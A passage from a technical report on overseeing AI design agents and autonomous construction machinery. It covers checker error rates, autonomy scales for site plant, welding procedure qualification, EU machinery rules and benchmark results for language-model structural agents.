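Connections need a separate check, since the bridge in Florida failed at a joint and Sleipner A failed at the end of a wall. At 30 kN per metre, the 8 m beam delivers 30 × 8 / 2 = 120 kN to the connection at each end. If the agent read the load as 20 kN per metre, the fabricator's engineer would receive a force of 80 kN and could correctly design a connection for the wrong load. The checker should compare the force on the drawing with the separate calculation, then follow it through the bolts and plates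 into the column.

Engineering New Zealand's *Evaluation Report and Checklist* (2024) groups the common design mistakes that reviewers find under headings such as loads, beams, bracing and connection detailing. The list is a reasonable starting point for a firm, but it doesn't show which mistakes reviewers missed.

Checking before the design is complete also helps. Engineers and Geoscientists BC suggests reviewing the concept before detailed design, to limit rework. Two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tried pausing an automated design program partway so that an engineer could judge the emerging shape. In one trial, the engineer marked an area that might fail early, and the program removed a strut and strengthened others. Construction Briefing's *AI can design key building elements* reports that designs made this way were better than fully automated ones. The researchers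 did not measure how many errors engineers catch.

### Keeping a record

Without a record, a firm cannot show what anyone examined. Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026), a guide to verifying machine-assisted architectural work, proposes recording the contribution, test, source, verifier and result as the work proceeds. For one beam load, an entry might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
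|---|---|
| Contribution | Agent read the design load on beam B12 as 20 kN per metre |
| Test | Engineer multiplied the floor load by the beam spacing |
| Source | Basis of design, revision C, page 4, and the architect's second-floor plan |
| Verifier | Name, licence number and date |
| Result | Wrong. Corrected to 30 kN per metre, and the other beams on the floor rechecked |

The guide illustrates the need with an imagined permit set, in which a language model combines the building code with another jurisdiction's amendment and cites a fire-resistance rule that does not exist in the adopted edition. Nobody is assigned to trace the citation. The architect sees the conclusion and seals the set without reading the rule. An entry with an empty "source" line would have shown, before the documents left the office, that nobody had checked the citation.

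According to Legal 500, a firm can still be liable if its record of checks is complete, and a missing record does not prove that nobody checked. Professional bodies agree that a qualified person must review AI output, but they have not set one binding review method for US architects. The amount of checking should depend on how hard an output is to check and what could happen if it is wrong.

If checkers record every correction in the result line, an engineering firm can also learn how often the agent is wrong and on which kinds of task, which it could not learn from signatures alone.

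### What a second checker adds

Suppose an agent sizes 1,000 beams and 2% have a serious error, one that would make the structure unsafe or non-compliant if nobody caught it. If a checker catches 16 of these 20 beams (80%), the other 4, or 0.4% of all the beams, still have a serious error.

A second checker who also catches 80%, and whose misses are independent of the first checker's, finds 3.2 of the remaining 4 on average. That leaves 0.8 beams in 1,000, or 0.08%.

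But both checkers may miss the same errors, perhaps because they trust the same wrong load in the basis of design. Suppose this is true of half of the 4 errors that the first checker missed. The second checker finds 80% of the other 2, or 1.6, which leaves 2.4. The final error rate is 0.24%, three times as high as with full independence.

The general formula is:

remaining errors = e × (1 − d) × [s + (1 − s) × (1 − d)]

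Here e is the initial error rate, d is the share of errors that each checker can catch, and s is the share of the first checker's misses that the second cannot see. With e = 0.02, d = 0.80 and s = 0.50, the formula gives 0.0024.

A more careful second checker does not help much in this case. If the second checker caught 95% of the visible errors, the final rate would only fall from 0.24% to 0.21%. Halving the shared blind spot, from 50% to 25%, would reduce it to 0.16%. It is therefore better to have a second checker who works from the original brief, uses a different method or comes from another firm than to ask for the same check with more care. If the designer and the checker both use AI tools, they should also find out whether the tools run on the same language model, since that could lead to the same misreading in both.

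The figures are averages for single beams, but real errors cluster. For example, one misread floor load could make all eighty beams in a building too weak.

### Measuring the checkers

The 80% in the calculation is an assumption, so a firm should not copy it into a safety argument. The firm can estimate its own figure by planting known errors in a copy of a real project, giving the copy to its usual checkers and counting how many they find. The errors should resemble the agent's likely mistakes, including misread loads and missing supports, and nobody should be able to issue the copy by accident.

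A small test gives only a rough estimate of the share of errors a checker catches. If a checker finds 16 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 80%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%. If the initial error rate is 2%, the error rate after one check could then be anywhere from about 0.12% to 0.88%.

Two checkers who work separately on a real design can also estimate how many errors they both missed. Suppose one finds 16 errors, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 16 × 15 / 12 = 20. Together they found 19, so about one remains. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. The method assumes that the checkers find errors independently. If there are errors that neither can see, the estimate will be too low, which is dangerous because the design will seem safer than it is.

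### Over-reliance on the machine

A checker may also catch a smaller share of errors as the AI improves, because people can over-rely on automation, accepting its output without checking it enough. If 2% of beams have a serious error, an engineer who reviews eighty in a morning should find one or two. At 0.2%, the engineer should find one about every six mornings. On most mornings the engineer would then only confirm correct answers, and could easily start skimming.

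A less careful checker could cancel the benefit of a better agent. Suppose an upgrade halves the share of beams with a serious error from 2% to 1%, but the checker relaxes and catches only 50% of those errors instead of 80%. The share of beams with an undetected serious error then rises from 0.4% to 0.5%. The firm therefore needs to test the agent and the checker together after an upgrade.

Jamieson and Skraaning's experiment in a simulated nuclear plant showed that automation does not always make people less attentive. But running a simulated plant is very different from approving a long list of beams, so we can't assume the same would happen in a design office.

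CG 300's ban on exchanging calculations suggests having the checker write down an expected load and moment before seeing the agent's. A checker who has already written 240 kN·m will probably question the agent's 160, but might have found a reason to accept it if they had seen it first. Smaller batches would also help, and an occasional planted error in a training copy might too, because checkers who know there is something to find have more reason to keep looking.

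### When checking costs more than the AI saves

For some tasks, careful checking takes up all the time that using an agent saves. Suppose an engineer takes 10 minutes to size each of eighty beams by hand. With an agent, setting up the task takes an hour, and correcting each of four wrong beams takes 20 minutes. The table leaves out the independent check that the building needs in every case. All the times are illustrative.

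| Work | By hand | AI, with each beam checked against its source | AI, with each beam recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sizing or setting up | 800 min | 60 min | 60 min |
| Checking the agent's work | None | 80 × 4 = 320 min | 80 × 9 = 720 min |
| Correcting errors | None | 80 min | 80 min |
| Total | 800 min | 460 min | 860 min |

The agent saves almost six hours with the shorter check and loses one hour with the full recalculation. It breaks even at 8.25 minutes of checking per beam. Level 2 therefore saves time only where checking an answer is clearly quicker than producing it. This is often the case for a load with a page reference, but less often for an unusual frame whose model the engineer has to rebuild.

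A firm can reduce the engineer's work without weakening the check. The engineer can confirm a floor load once for all the beams that share it, and leave the utilisation ratios to a program.

A second check is harder to justify because it takes more time per error caught. At 9 minutes per beam, checking 1,000 beams takes 150 hours. In the earlier calculation, the first checker catches 16 serious errors, at about 9 hours each. A fully independent second checker catches 3.2 more, at about 47 hours each, and one who shares half of the first checker's blind spots catches 1.6, at about 94 hours each. That may still be worthwhile for a transfer beam that holds up three storeys. For the ordinary beams in a small store, the firm could reasonably spend the time on a better first check.

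Firms have a commercial incentive to shorten the check until the AI appears to save money, much as the scope of the Florida review shrank along with its fee. A firm can guard against this by writing down what the check must cover before estimating the saving. If the agent then saves nothing, the firm can keep it at level 1 for that task or size the beams by hand.

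## Autonomy levels for factory and site machines

An engineer can delete a wrong beam from the working copy of an agent's schedule, but an excavator acts directly on the site. If its bucket is about to cut a buried power cable, nobody can review the movement first, and the person in danger may be a labourer in the trench who has never seen the plan.

Someone watching a machine also has only a second or two to react, whereas an engineer can take a day to approve a beam schedule. If the end of an excavator's arm moves at 2 m per second and the supervisor needs 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and press the stop button, the arm travels 3 m before it starts to brake.

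Level 3 on the working scale, where a person approves the work before release, therefore needs a physical equivalent. People can approve the plan before the machine starts. They can also inspect the trench or weld before anyone covers or loads it, as they already do at hold points. The table below adapts the illustrative scale on that basis.

| Level | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
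| 0 | Nothing automatic | Make every movement unaided |
| 1 | Shows the operator where to dig, drill or weld | Make every movement |
| 2 | Proposes each cut or hole and waits | Confirm each one, then check the result |
| 3 | Completes a bounded task from an approved plan | Inspect the result before anyone covers or loads it |
| 4 | Finishes tasks within set limits and hands them to the next trade | Check samples and exceptions |
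| 5 | Works without set limits | Nothing as routine |

Approving the plan and inspecting the result don't protect someone who walks behind the machine while it works. A firm therefore has to limit the machine's movement as well as its work, and the movement limits must operate without waiting for a person to act.

### TRL's levels for construction plant

In the UK, National Highways commissioned a scale for heavy construction machinery, which the British call "plant". The *Connected and Autonomous Plant Autonomous Capability Framework*, from the Transport Research Laboratory (TRL), adapts the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues and adds a fifth column for responsibility and fallback.

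| Level | Observe | Understand | Decide | Act | Responsibility and fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Person | Person | Person | Person | Person monitors and judges when to take over |
| 1 | Both | System compares readings with thresholds | System lists options, person may choose another | Person acts, system guides | System asks the person to take over |
| 2 | System | System also predicts | System lists options, person must choose one | Person acts, system can block or correct | System handles it |
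| 3 | | System also learns from results | System chooses, person can override | System acts, person can intervene | |
| 4 | | | System chooses, no override | System acts, no override | |

The level numbers are not comparable across columns. Browne, Walker and colleagues (2022) warn in *A Taxonomy for Connected Autonomous Plant*, a shorter account of the same work, that level 2 in one stage does not mean the same amount of automation as level 2 in another.

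Some combinations cannot work. TRL's rule is that a person or system with no part in an earlier stage should have none in a later one, because it would lack the information. For example, a machine that observes nothing cannot stop its operator from hitting something, and a person cannot make the decisions unaided if only the machine observes. A site manager could use this rule to reject a bad arrangement before work starts, such as asking a remote supervisor who cannot see the trench to decide by text message whether to continue digging.

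TRL's example of a workable combination is a compactor, a heavy roller that firms up soil, at Observe 1, Understand 2, Decide 3 and Act 3. The operator and the machine both monitor the ground. The machine predicts what will happen, then chooses and carries out the next action, but the operator can override it. Act 4 would not fit because the operator could change the decision but not stop the machine from acting on it. TRL derived the valid combinations from compaction alone and accepts that other uses may allow different ones.

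About thirty organisations reviewed a draft in 2021 and rated it 4 out of 5 for ease of understanding and 3.9 for usefulness. Those scores do not show whether two site managers would give the same machine the same levels. TRL's levels describe what a machine can do, so a contractor still has to decide how much of that to authorise on a particular site.

### Operators, supervisors and zones

ISO's *Earth-moving machinery* (2025), also known as ISO 7334, defines terms and autonomy levels but sets no safety requirements. It gives a level to each "use case", a collection of tasks under stated conditions, so a bulldozer can have different levels for pushing soil, breaking up hard ground and travelling. At levels 1 to 3, the operator keeps ultimate responsibility for safe operation, even when an automatic feature is meant to reduce a hazard.

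ISO distinguishes an operator from a "supervisor of autonomous system", who oversees the machine but controls it only indirectly and does not perform the fallback. Anyone who can bring the machine to a state of acceptable risk counts as an operator. A site employee with a working remote stop button is therefore probably an operator, whatever their job title. A contract that provides for "one supervisor for four machines" should specify whether that person is an operator or a supervisor in the ISO sense.

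Neither TRL nor ISO sets a number of machines per supervisor, but a simple calculation shows what matters. Suppose each of n machines needs a person's attention for a fraction p of the time, at random moments. The chance that at least two need it at once is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

If each machine needs 12 minutes of attention an hour, the probability p that it needs attention at any given moment is 0.2. Two machines then need the supervisor at the same time 4% of the time, and at least two of four machines do about 18% of the time. The true figures may well be higher because machines tend to need help at the same time, such as when heavy rain softens the ground under them all. If every waiting machine is safe where it stands, a queue only causes delay. Otherwise, even two machines may be too many for one person.

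ISO calls the area set aside for machines in autonomous mode an "autonomous operating zone". TRL describes a strict version, which people and other vehicles cannot enter. The machine then needs little or no collision avoidance, but the site must reliably keep them out. In a shared area, the machine must distinguish a worker in a trench from the soil in it.

The zone has to extend beyond the machine's reach. Suppose an excavator can reach 9 m from its centre and takes 2 seconds to detect a person and stop. Someone walking at 1.6 m per second covers 3.2 m in that time, so detection has to start at least 12.2 m from the centre. If the excavator may also travel towards the person at 1 m per second, the zone needs another 2 m. A real zone also needs a margin for slopes, loose loads and sensors that react slowly in dust.

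AEM, the North American equipment manufacturers' association, sets out its own scale from 0 to 5 in *Levels of Autonomy for Non-Road Equipment* (2025). Its level 5 is closer to level 4 on the working scale, because the machine works within a pre-defined boundary and an operator can take control at any time. AEM also gives remote excavator operation as an example of level 3, which is confusing because the remote operator still controls the digging.

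### Driving is only part of the job

The driving levels of SAE J3016 are so familiar that people apply them to machines whose main work isn't driving. KHL's *What are the stages of autonomy?*, a trade-press guide, defines level 1 for loaders and excavators as control of either the steering or the speed, but not both. An excavator that drives itself to a trench and waits for a person to dig would rank higher on that scale than one that digs the trench by itself after a person parks it.

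*Towards a Standard Taxonomy for Levels of Automation in Heavy-Duty Mobile Machinery* makes this objection and proposes a grid of six levels of driving by six levels of "manipulation", which means handling material with a bucket, blade or hook. The self-driving excavator might be at level 4 for driving and 0 for manipulation, and the self-digging one at 0 for driving and 4 for manipulation. A grid of 36 cells is unwieldy as a label, but any one machine can be described with two numbers.

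The two kinds of work also need separate operating envelopes. TRL points out that an excavator may be able to cross a steep side slope safely but not dig there, because the digging forces would destabilise it. A crane that can travel across firm ground may likewise be unable to lift a beam while standing on it.

Conditions can also move outside a machine's operating envelope overnight, which does not normally happen with a floor beam. ISO therefore distinguishes between the conditions the manufacturer designed for, the conditions expected on site, and the current conditions around the machine. An excavator might be designed for firm ground and sent to a site surveyed as firm, but a night of rain can soften the ground so that it no longer matches the design or the survey. A person or sensor has to check the ground before each shift, and the permit should identify that person or sensor.

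TRL's list of things to specify includes ground strength, buried services, dust, wind, darkness, low sun and communications. It also includes poor coordination between subcontractors, because a new structure may appear where the machine's map shows open ground.

### Where construction robots stand

Most research on construction robots is about machines that follow a person's plan. *Human–Robot Collaboration in Construction* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) sorts 259 articles published since 2000 by how much the robot senses, plans and does for itself.

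| Category | What the robot does | Articles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprogramming | Follows a fixed program or remote control | 135 | 52% |
| Adaptive manipulation | Uses sensors to fit a person's plan to the actual material | 72 | 28% |
| Imitation learning | Learns the work from people | 3 | 1% |
| Improvisatory control | Plans and works while a person supervises and can change the plan | 18 | 7% |
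| Full autonomy | Does everything without intervention | 31 | 12% |

The first two categories make up 80% of the total. The 12% for full autonomy is a share of the articles reviewed, not of the robots on building sites, and an article may describe a single laboratory trial.

*Advancing Improvisation in Human-Robot Construction Collaboration* (Atibila, Kamat and Menassa, 2026) reviewed 214 articles from 2010 to 2025 and again found research concentrated at the lower levels. Kamat and Menassa also worked on the 2021 review, so the 2026 review is more an update than an independent confirmation.

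The top category in Liang and colleagues' scale is a robot that works without human help, while in Atibila and colleagues' scale it is a person and a robot solving an unexpected problem together. The second is closer to how building crews work, but there is a limit to improvising in structural work. If a robot finds a pipe where a bracket should go and drills 200 mm to the left, it may have changed the design, and the engineer has to approve the new position.

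Industry reports broadly agree with the research. Brown's *How far are we into construction's autonomous pathway?* cites a manager at the equipment supplier Danfoss, who puts construction vehicles mostly between levels 1 and 3. The article also cites a survey by Hexagon, which sells autonomous technology, in which 84% of contractors had adopted such technology "at some level". That could include a bulldozer whose blade adjusts itself, so the figure is little evidence of machines working alone.

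### A bulldozer and a drilling robot

Automatic grade control is a common example on site. The operator drives the bulldozer while the machine adjusts the blade's height to match a digital model of the finished ground. Brown writes that almost all new bulldozers have it. Hilti's Jaibot, which drills holes in concrete ceilings for pipes and cables, is more autonomous. *A Taxonomy-based Approach to Analyze the Impacts of Automation on Human Workers' Qualifications* (Chen and Ilbeigi, 2022) examines how the Jaibot changes the work of plumbers' helpers.

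| | Bulldozer with grade control | Jaibot |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted actions | Set the blade height from the digital model | Position itself, drill and mark holes from the digital plan |
| What the person does | Drives, watches the area and can take over | Directs the robot and monitors the drilling |
| Exclusion zone | None beyond the usual rules for a crewed machine | The operator works close by, without physical contact |
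| Machines per person | One | One |
| Published results | A supplier's claim that some sites no longer need a grader to finish the surface | Experts' views on skills, with no figures for accuracy or speed |

On the adapted scale, the bulldozer's blade is at level 3 if somebody surveys the surface before the next layer goes on, while its driving is at level 0. The Jaibot's drilling is at level 3 if somebody checks the holes before installers hang pipes from them. Neither machine lets one person supervise a fleet, so neither gives evidence about how many machines a person can safely supervise.

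Chen and Ilbeigi consulted people who had used the Jaibot and found that it reduces the need for strength, a steady hand and good near vision, and increases the need for troubleshooting and equipment maintenance. The finding about near vision calls for some caution in structural work, because a person drilling by hand can often see or feel the bit hit reinforcement and stop. Filling the hole does not restore a cut bar, so if the robot takes over the drilling, its operating envelope needs a maximum depth, a plan of the reinforcement and a rule for what to do when the drill meets steel.

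Rollers may be the next machines to work alone, because they repeat a simple movement over a defined area. Brown reports that Trimble, a positioning company, successfully tested an autonomous roller on a working site in Canada, but gives no release date and no figures for compaction quality or how many times a person had to intervene.

A Trimble director quoted by Brown prefers to automate particular workflows, such as digging a 200 m trench, and thinks it makes no sense to automate everything. The Danfoss manager also favours automating tasks one by one, because most construction machines do many different jobs. A contractor can write a clear envelope for digging a 200 m trench much more easily than for operating an excavator in general.

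### Welding procedures as an existing gate

Steel fabricators already have a way of authorising a process when they cannot fully test its product. An inspector can look at a weld and scan it for cracks, but nobody can measure its strength directly without cutting it up. The fabricator therefore tests the procedure before using it:

1. An engineer writes a trial procedure that states the type of steel, the shape of the joint, the filler metal, the shielding gas, the current, the voltage, the speed and any preheating.
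2. A welder or robot makes a test piece, and somebody records the actual values.
3. A laboratory cuts up the test piece and pulls and bends the samples. Where toughness matters, it also strikes them.
4. If the samples pass, the fabricator may use the procedure within stated ranges.
5. If an "essential variable", one that could affect the weld's properties, moves outside its range, the fabricator must test again.

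The American structural welding code also accepts some common procedures without a new test if the fabricator stays within the code's limits. Welders and machine operators still need a separate qualification to use these procedures.

This is very close to an operating envelope with a gate. It also shows why limits on single variables may not be enough. The heat that a weld puts into each millimetre of steel is roughly:

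heat per mm = voltage × current / travel speed

At 28 volts, 250 amps and 6 mm per second, the heat input is 28 × 250 / 6, or about 1,170 joules per mm. If voltage may vary by 7%, current by 10% and speed by 25%, a robot can raise voltage and current to their upper limits and cut speed to its lower limit while staying within every range. Doing so multiplies the heat input by 1.07 × 1.10 / 0.75, a 57% increase. Too much heat can make the steel beside the weld less tough, so codes may limit heat input as well as voltage, current and speed. The floor-beam envelope similarly capped bending moment as well as span and load.

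### Robots and printers that adjust themselves

Many welding robots already adjust to the piece in front of them. If a camera or other sensor finds that the gap between two plates is wider than planned, the program slows the torch to fill it. Welding qualification can cover these adjustments if the program is fixed and cannot leave the tested ranges. The fabricator should make test pieces at the worst combinations of settings, not just mid-range ones, and treat a new software version as an essential variable.

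The method doesn't work if the robot keeps learning after the test. It may respond to the same gap with one speed in March and another in June, and the test piece in the fabricator's records would then have been made by a version of the controller that no longer exists. The fabricator could freeze the software during production, use the collected data to train a new version separately, and qualify that version before switching to it. As with the floor-beam agent, a separate program should enforce the limits, in this case on current and speed.

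Even when its model is frozen, a controller that works from camera images might respond to paint, glare or a dirty lens, unlike an ordinary welding program. Welding engineers have a settled list of variables that affect a joint, but nobody has an equally settled list of the visual conditions that might affect the controller. The firm has to look for them by deliberately changing the conditions and checking whether the controller's settings change.

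Much of this carries over to 3D printing. Printing metal with a welding arc lays down one weld on top of another, so heat matters in the same way. For concrete, the essential variables could include the mix, the pumping rate, the temperature and the time between layers. A printer that waits longer because its model predicts that the lower layer is too soft may prevent a collapse, but the wait can weaken the bond between the layers. Printing one wall successfully is not enough to qualify the material or the range of pauses.

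ISO (2021), a document on assessing the risks of machine learning in machinery, makes a similar distinction. It covers learning systems designed to act within specific limits and excludes those designed to act beyond them with unpredictable effects. It also excludes AI used in safety systems, such as sensors that protect people.

### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

Safety systems of that kind fall under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* describes this as a cut-off date, with no period when both apply. BAuA's *The new European Machinery Regulation*, from the German federal institute for occupational safety, gives the same date, although a summary from the European Parliament gives 14 January. The old rules still cover machines placed on the market before the cut-off.

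According to CEMA, the European farm machinery association, the regulation provides for a supervisor for autonomous mobile machines. The machine must send the supervisor information and alerts, and the supervisor must be able to stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. The machine must also travel safely within a defined working area, using either physical borders or obstacle detection. The supervisor's powers make that person an "operator" in ISO's vocabulary, so a site that follows both should list the person's duties rather than rely on the title.

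Mondo Macchina, an Italian trade magazine, adds that the manufacturer's risk assessment must, where appropriate, include hazards from autonomous and evolving behaviour. Other new requirements cover protection against alteration, including by cyberattack, and against contact with live overhead power lines, a familiar danger for excavators and cranes.

The rules are stricter if machine learning performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping the machine. According to the certification company Nemko, an independent "notified body", not the manufacturer, must certify self-evolving safety components and machines that contain them.

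The EU's separate AI Act changed in 2026. Its rules for high-risk AI built into products now apply from 2 August 2028 (Pala, 2026, *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*), but machinery is no longer directly subject to them. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, an opinion piece in Social Europe, objects that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent duties on matters such as data quality. The European Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to that regulation.

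The more detailed technical standards for earth-moving machines are also incomplete. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019) sets safety requirements for autonomous machines and remains current, but two further standards are drafts. ISO 6135, *Earth moving machinery*, covers whether a machine's intended behaviour is safe. ISO 25366, *Earth-moving machinery*, covers how to verify automated control, including systems whose output is uncertain.

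The regulation's safety rules protect people from the machine, but meeting them does not certify the building. A welding robot could meet them all and still make welds that are too small, so the fabricator also needs a qualified welding procedure.

### From approved model to cut steel

After the engineer releases the 8 m floor beam for construction, its data passes through several pieces of software before a machine drills the steel, and each transfer can introduce an error.

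| Step | What can go wrong | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The detailer takes the beam from the structural model | An old revision, or a changed steel grade | Compare the revision, section, grade and end forces with the released documents |
| The detailer adds plates, holes and welds | A weld size copied from a similar joint | Compare every connection with its calculation |
| Software exports a file for the machine | Missing holes, swapped faces, lost notes | Read the file back and overlay it on the detailed model |
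| Shop software assigns the beam to steel in stock | The right size in the wrong grade | Scan the mark on the steel against the file |
| The machine cuts and drills | Steel loaded back to front, or a worn or wrongly measured tool | Measure the first piece, then samples |
| A robot welds the plates | Gap wider than the tested range | Stop and call a welding engineer |

Site crews usually notice errors of shape. If the software swaps the two ends of a beam with different hole patterns, the bolts will not fit, and the project loses a day. Errors of strength are more dangerous because the part still fits, so the crew has no reason to stop. For example, the calculation may require an 8 mm fillet weld (a triangular weld in the corner between two plates) while the file specifies 6 mm. The weld's capacity is roughly proportional to its size, so it falls to 75%, and a utilisation ratio of 0.85 rises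 to 0.85 / 0.75, or 1.13, which is above the limit of 1.

Checks on the transfer should therefore concentrate on grades, thicknesses and welds, even though wrong holes cause more visible trouble. A checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can confirm that nobody has altered the file since approval. It cannot detect an export error, because the error would already be in the approved file. Finding one requires comparing the file with the model it came from.

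Earthworks contractors often receive paper plans and have to rebuild a digital model that already exists. The Trimble director told Brown that people make errors when they do this. Sending the engineer's model directly would remove that step, but the contractor should still compare a few levels and distances with the approved drawings.

The machine's position must also be accurate, because even a perfect file will produce a trench in the wrong place if the position is wrong. TRL gives an accuracy of better than 50 mm for corrected satellite positioning and about 1 mm for dedicated laser lines. Corrected satellite positioning is good enough for many trenches but far too imprecise for drilling anchor holes that must line up with the base of a steel column. The file's operating envelope should therefore name the positioning system as well as the machine.

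## Evidence needed to raise a level

A design office cannot test a beam schedule the way a fabricator cuts up a test weld to check a welding procedure, so it has to judge an agent on more indirect evidence. Suppose the firm wants to raise the floor-beam agent from level 3 to level 4 for spans up to 7 m, so that the agent merges its own sections. If the consequence cap allows this, the decision depends on the evidence.

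The firm should first write down what it is trying to show. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "bounded claim" that a particular system works reliably at a stated autonomy level, in a stated setting, for stated actions and under stated controls. The working draft is about banks, but the idea suits structures because a test can disprove each part of the claim. For example, a tester could check whether fewer than 1% of beams inside the operating envelope have a serious error, whereas "the agent is reliable" is too vague to test.

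### From benchmark to live work

The sequence below is illustrative. Each stage fills a gap left by the one before it.

| Stage | What the firm does | What it can show | What it cannot show | What it could justify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Runs the agent on published problems with known answers | Whether the agent can do this kind of task | How it handles the firm's own briefs and drawings | Level 1, or a replay |
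| Replay | Gives the agent the inputs of completed projects and compares results | Performance on the firm's usual mix of work | How it copes with questions and revisions during a job | Shadow running |
| Shadow running | Runs the agent on live work without using its output | Performance on incomplete and changing information | How engineers behave once they rely on it | Level 2 |
| Fully checked live use | Uses the output after people check all of it | Error rates, the checkers' catch rate and the time saved | What happens when most outputs go unchecked | Level 3 and, after a longer record, level 4 |
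| Sampled live use | Checks samples and exceptions | Whether the error rate stays low | Most one-off errors | Keeping level 4 |

In a replay, the agent must receive the documents as they stood when the engineer started, because the final drawings contain the answer. The issued design may also be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer-service benchmark because other researchers had found errors in the tasks. A design office should therefore have an engineer settle each disagreement between the agent and the archive, rather than automatically count it against the agent.

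Shadow running needs a similar referee. The project engineer finishes the beam design before seeing the agent's version, and another engineer judges the differences without knowing which version is the agent's. The comparison also measures how often the firm's own engineers make serious errors, which few firms know.

Fully checked live use is good evidence only if reviewers actually check the work. Hsu and colleagues would look at how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. If reviewers approve by reflex, the system counts as more autonomous than its settings suggest. On the working scale, a level 3 agent whose approver accepts every package without checking it is in practice close to level 4, and months of such approvals are not evidence that its beams were right.

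Sampling catches widespread errors much better than isolated ones. If an engineer checks a random 10% of beams and recognises every error in them, they have a 10% chance of finding a single wrong beam. They have a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of finding an error that affects eight beams, and will almost certainly find a misread load that affects all eighty beams in a building.

### What to count

An overall success rate hides the errors that matter most, so the firm should track at least four measures at every stage:

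- Serious errors by type, such as misread loads, wrong spans and wrong supports. Each type needs a different remedy.
- Wrong acceptances, where the system marks a faulty design as passing.
- Missed escalations, where the system carries on when it should have stopped and asked. The test cases must include missing information, contradictions and beams outside the envelope, or there will be nothing to miss.
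- Agreement across repeated runs of the same case.

A wrong-acceptance rate needs a stated denominator, because a supplier could truthfully quote two different figures for the same results. Suppose 20 of 1,000 beams are faulty, and the system accepts 5 of them along with all 980 sound ones. It has wrongly accepted 25% of the faulty beams, but only about 0.5% of the beams it accepted are faulty.

Rabanser and colleagues score agreement on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Five successes out of five score 1, and three out of five score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so an agent that fails every run by misreading the same load gets a perfect score. Agreement helps find unstable behaviour, but it does not measure accuracy.

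Researchers ran 15 language models five times per task on two benchmarks, one of general assistance and one of customer service. Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. They usually handled tool failures, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded without changing the meaning. On the general benchmark, newer models were no better than older ones at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. None of the tasks involved structural work, but the last result is a reason not to use an agent's own confidence to decide which beams an engineer checks.

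Averages can hide a severe failure. Rabanser and colleagues therefore keep safety violations out of their overall reliability score, and Hsu and colleagues set "floors", pass-or-fail conditions, any one of which can block approval. For the floor beams, one such condition could be that the agent never merges a beam from outside its envelope.

### StructureClaw-Bench

One of the more demanding published tests of structural agents is StructureClaw-Bench, from July 2026. Qin, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *StructureClaw*, describe both the benchmark and a system they built for this kind of work. It has 150 scenarios, half in English and half in Chinese, in three groups of 50:

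- Standard workflows give a complete written request for a beam, truss, frame or similar structure. The agent must build the model and analyse it.
- Interactive scenarios contain missing, contradictory or invalid information, or ask for something the system does not support. The agent must ask, recover or decline to run the analysis.
- Drawing-reading scenarios supply an image (35 cases) or a DXF file, a common format for computer drawings (15 cases). The agent must rebuild the structure as a working model.

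Each system attempted every scenario three times. An attempt succeeds only if it meets every requirement the scenario sets. In a standard workflow, the points, members and loads must match a reference model one for one, and the supports must be identical. Positions may differ by up to 0.05 m, and member properties and loads by up to 5%. The solver's results must usually agree within 1%.

Nine language models ran the standard workflows in two set-ups. The generic set-up gave them only general structural guidance and the requested type of analysis. The full system also let them choose guidance written for the particular type of structure, with more specific validation.

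| Share of 1,350 attempts that | Generic set-up | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Produced a model | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| Produced analysis results | 63.4% | 92.3% |
| Matched the reference model | 25.0% | 84.1% |
| Also matched the reference results | 24.4% | 83.6% |
| Passed every assertion | 22.0% | 82.9% |

A firm that counted finished models would have scored the generic set-up at 87.0%, about four times its real success rate. Geng, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in an earlier test, reported in *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis*. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to write code for 20 frames, 88.5% of the programs ran but only 37% were correct. Most errors were in the geometry, such as a missing point or a beam between the wrong bays.

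Both set-ups in StructureClaw-Bench used the same nine models, so the improvement came from the software around them. But several parts of that software changed at once, so the test cannot show which of them helped.

The results for all three groups, using the full system, were:

| Group | Success per attempt, all models | Succeeded in all three trials, all models | Best model per attempt | Best model in all three trials |
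|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard workflows | 82.9% | 67.3% | 97.3% (GLM-5.2) | 92.0% |
| Interactive | 82.6% | 72.4% | 90.0% (GLM-5.2) | 82.0% |
| Drawing reading | 53.2% | 32.7% | 76.7% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) | 56.0% |

The three-trial figures for all models are percentages of scenario-model pairs, each pair being one model working on one scenario. In the standard group, 26.9% of pairs succeeded in one or two of the three trials. An engineer who got a correct result from one of these pairs could easily get a wrong one on the next try.

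The interactive group provides a rare measurement of missed escalations. The systems asked for clarification in 95.8% of the cases that required it, missing about one in 24, and held back the analysis in 97.9% of the cases where they should have. Claude Opus 4.8 met all 303 of its requirements to ask or hold back but completed only 84.7% of the interactive attempts, so escalation and task completion need separate scores.

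Of the task groups, the systems scored lowest on drawing reading. They identified the type of structure 79.8% of the time, but only 53.5% of attempts matched the reference model. Kimi-K2.6 came second in the interactive group with 88.7% and last in drawing reading with 13.3%. These results support setting a separate level for each task and having the floor-beam agent continue to take spans from the architect's model.

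The people who built the system also wrote the benchmark, and its strict matching can reject a valid alternative model. Qin and colleagues do not claim that the results show competence to design autonomously. Newer AI models have since appeared. A firm can test them on the benchmark because its code and scenarios are public, but these models may have been trained on the answers.

### How many cases are enough

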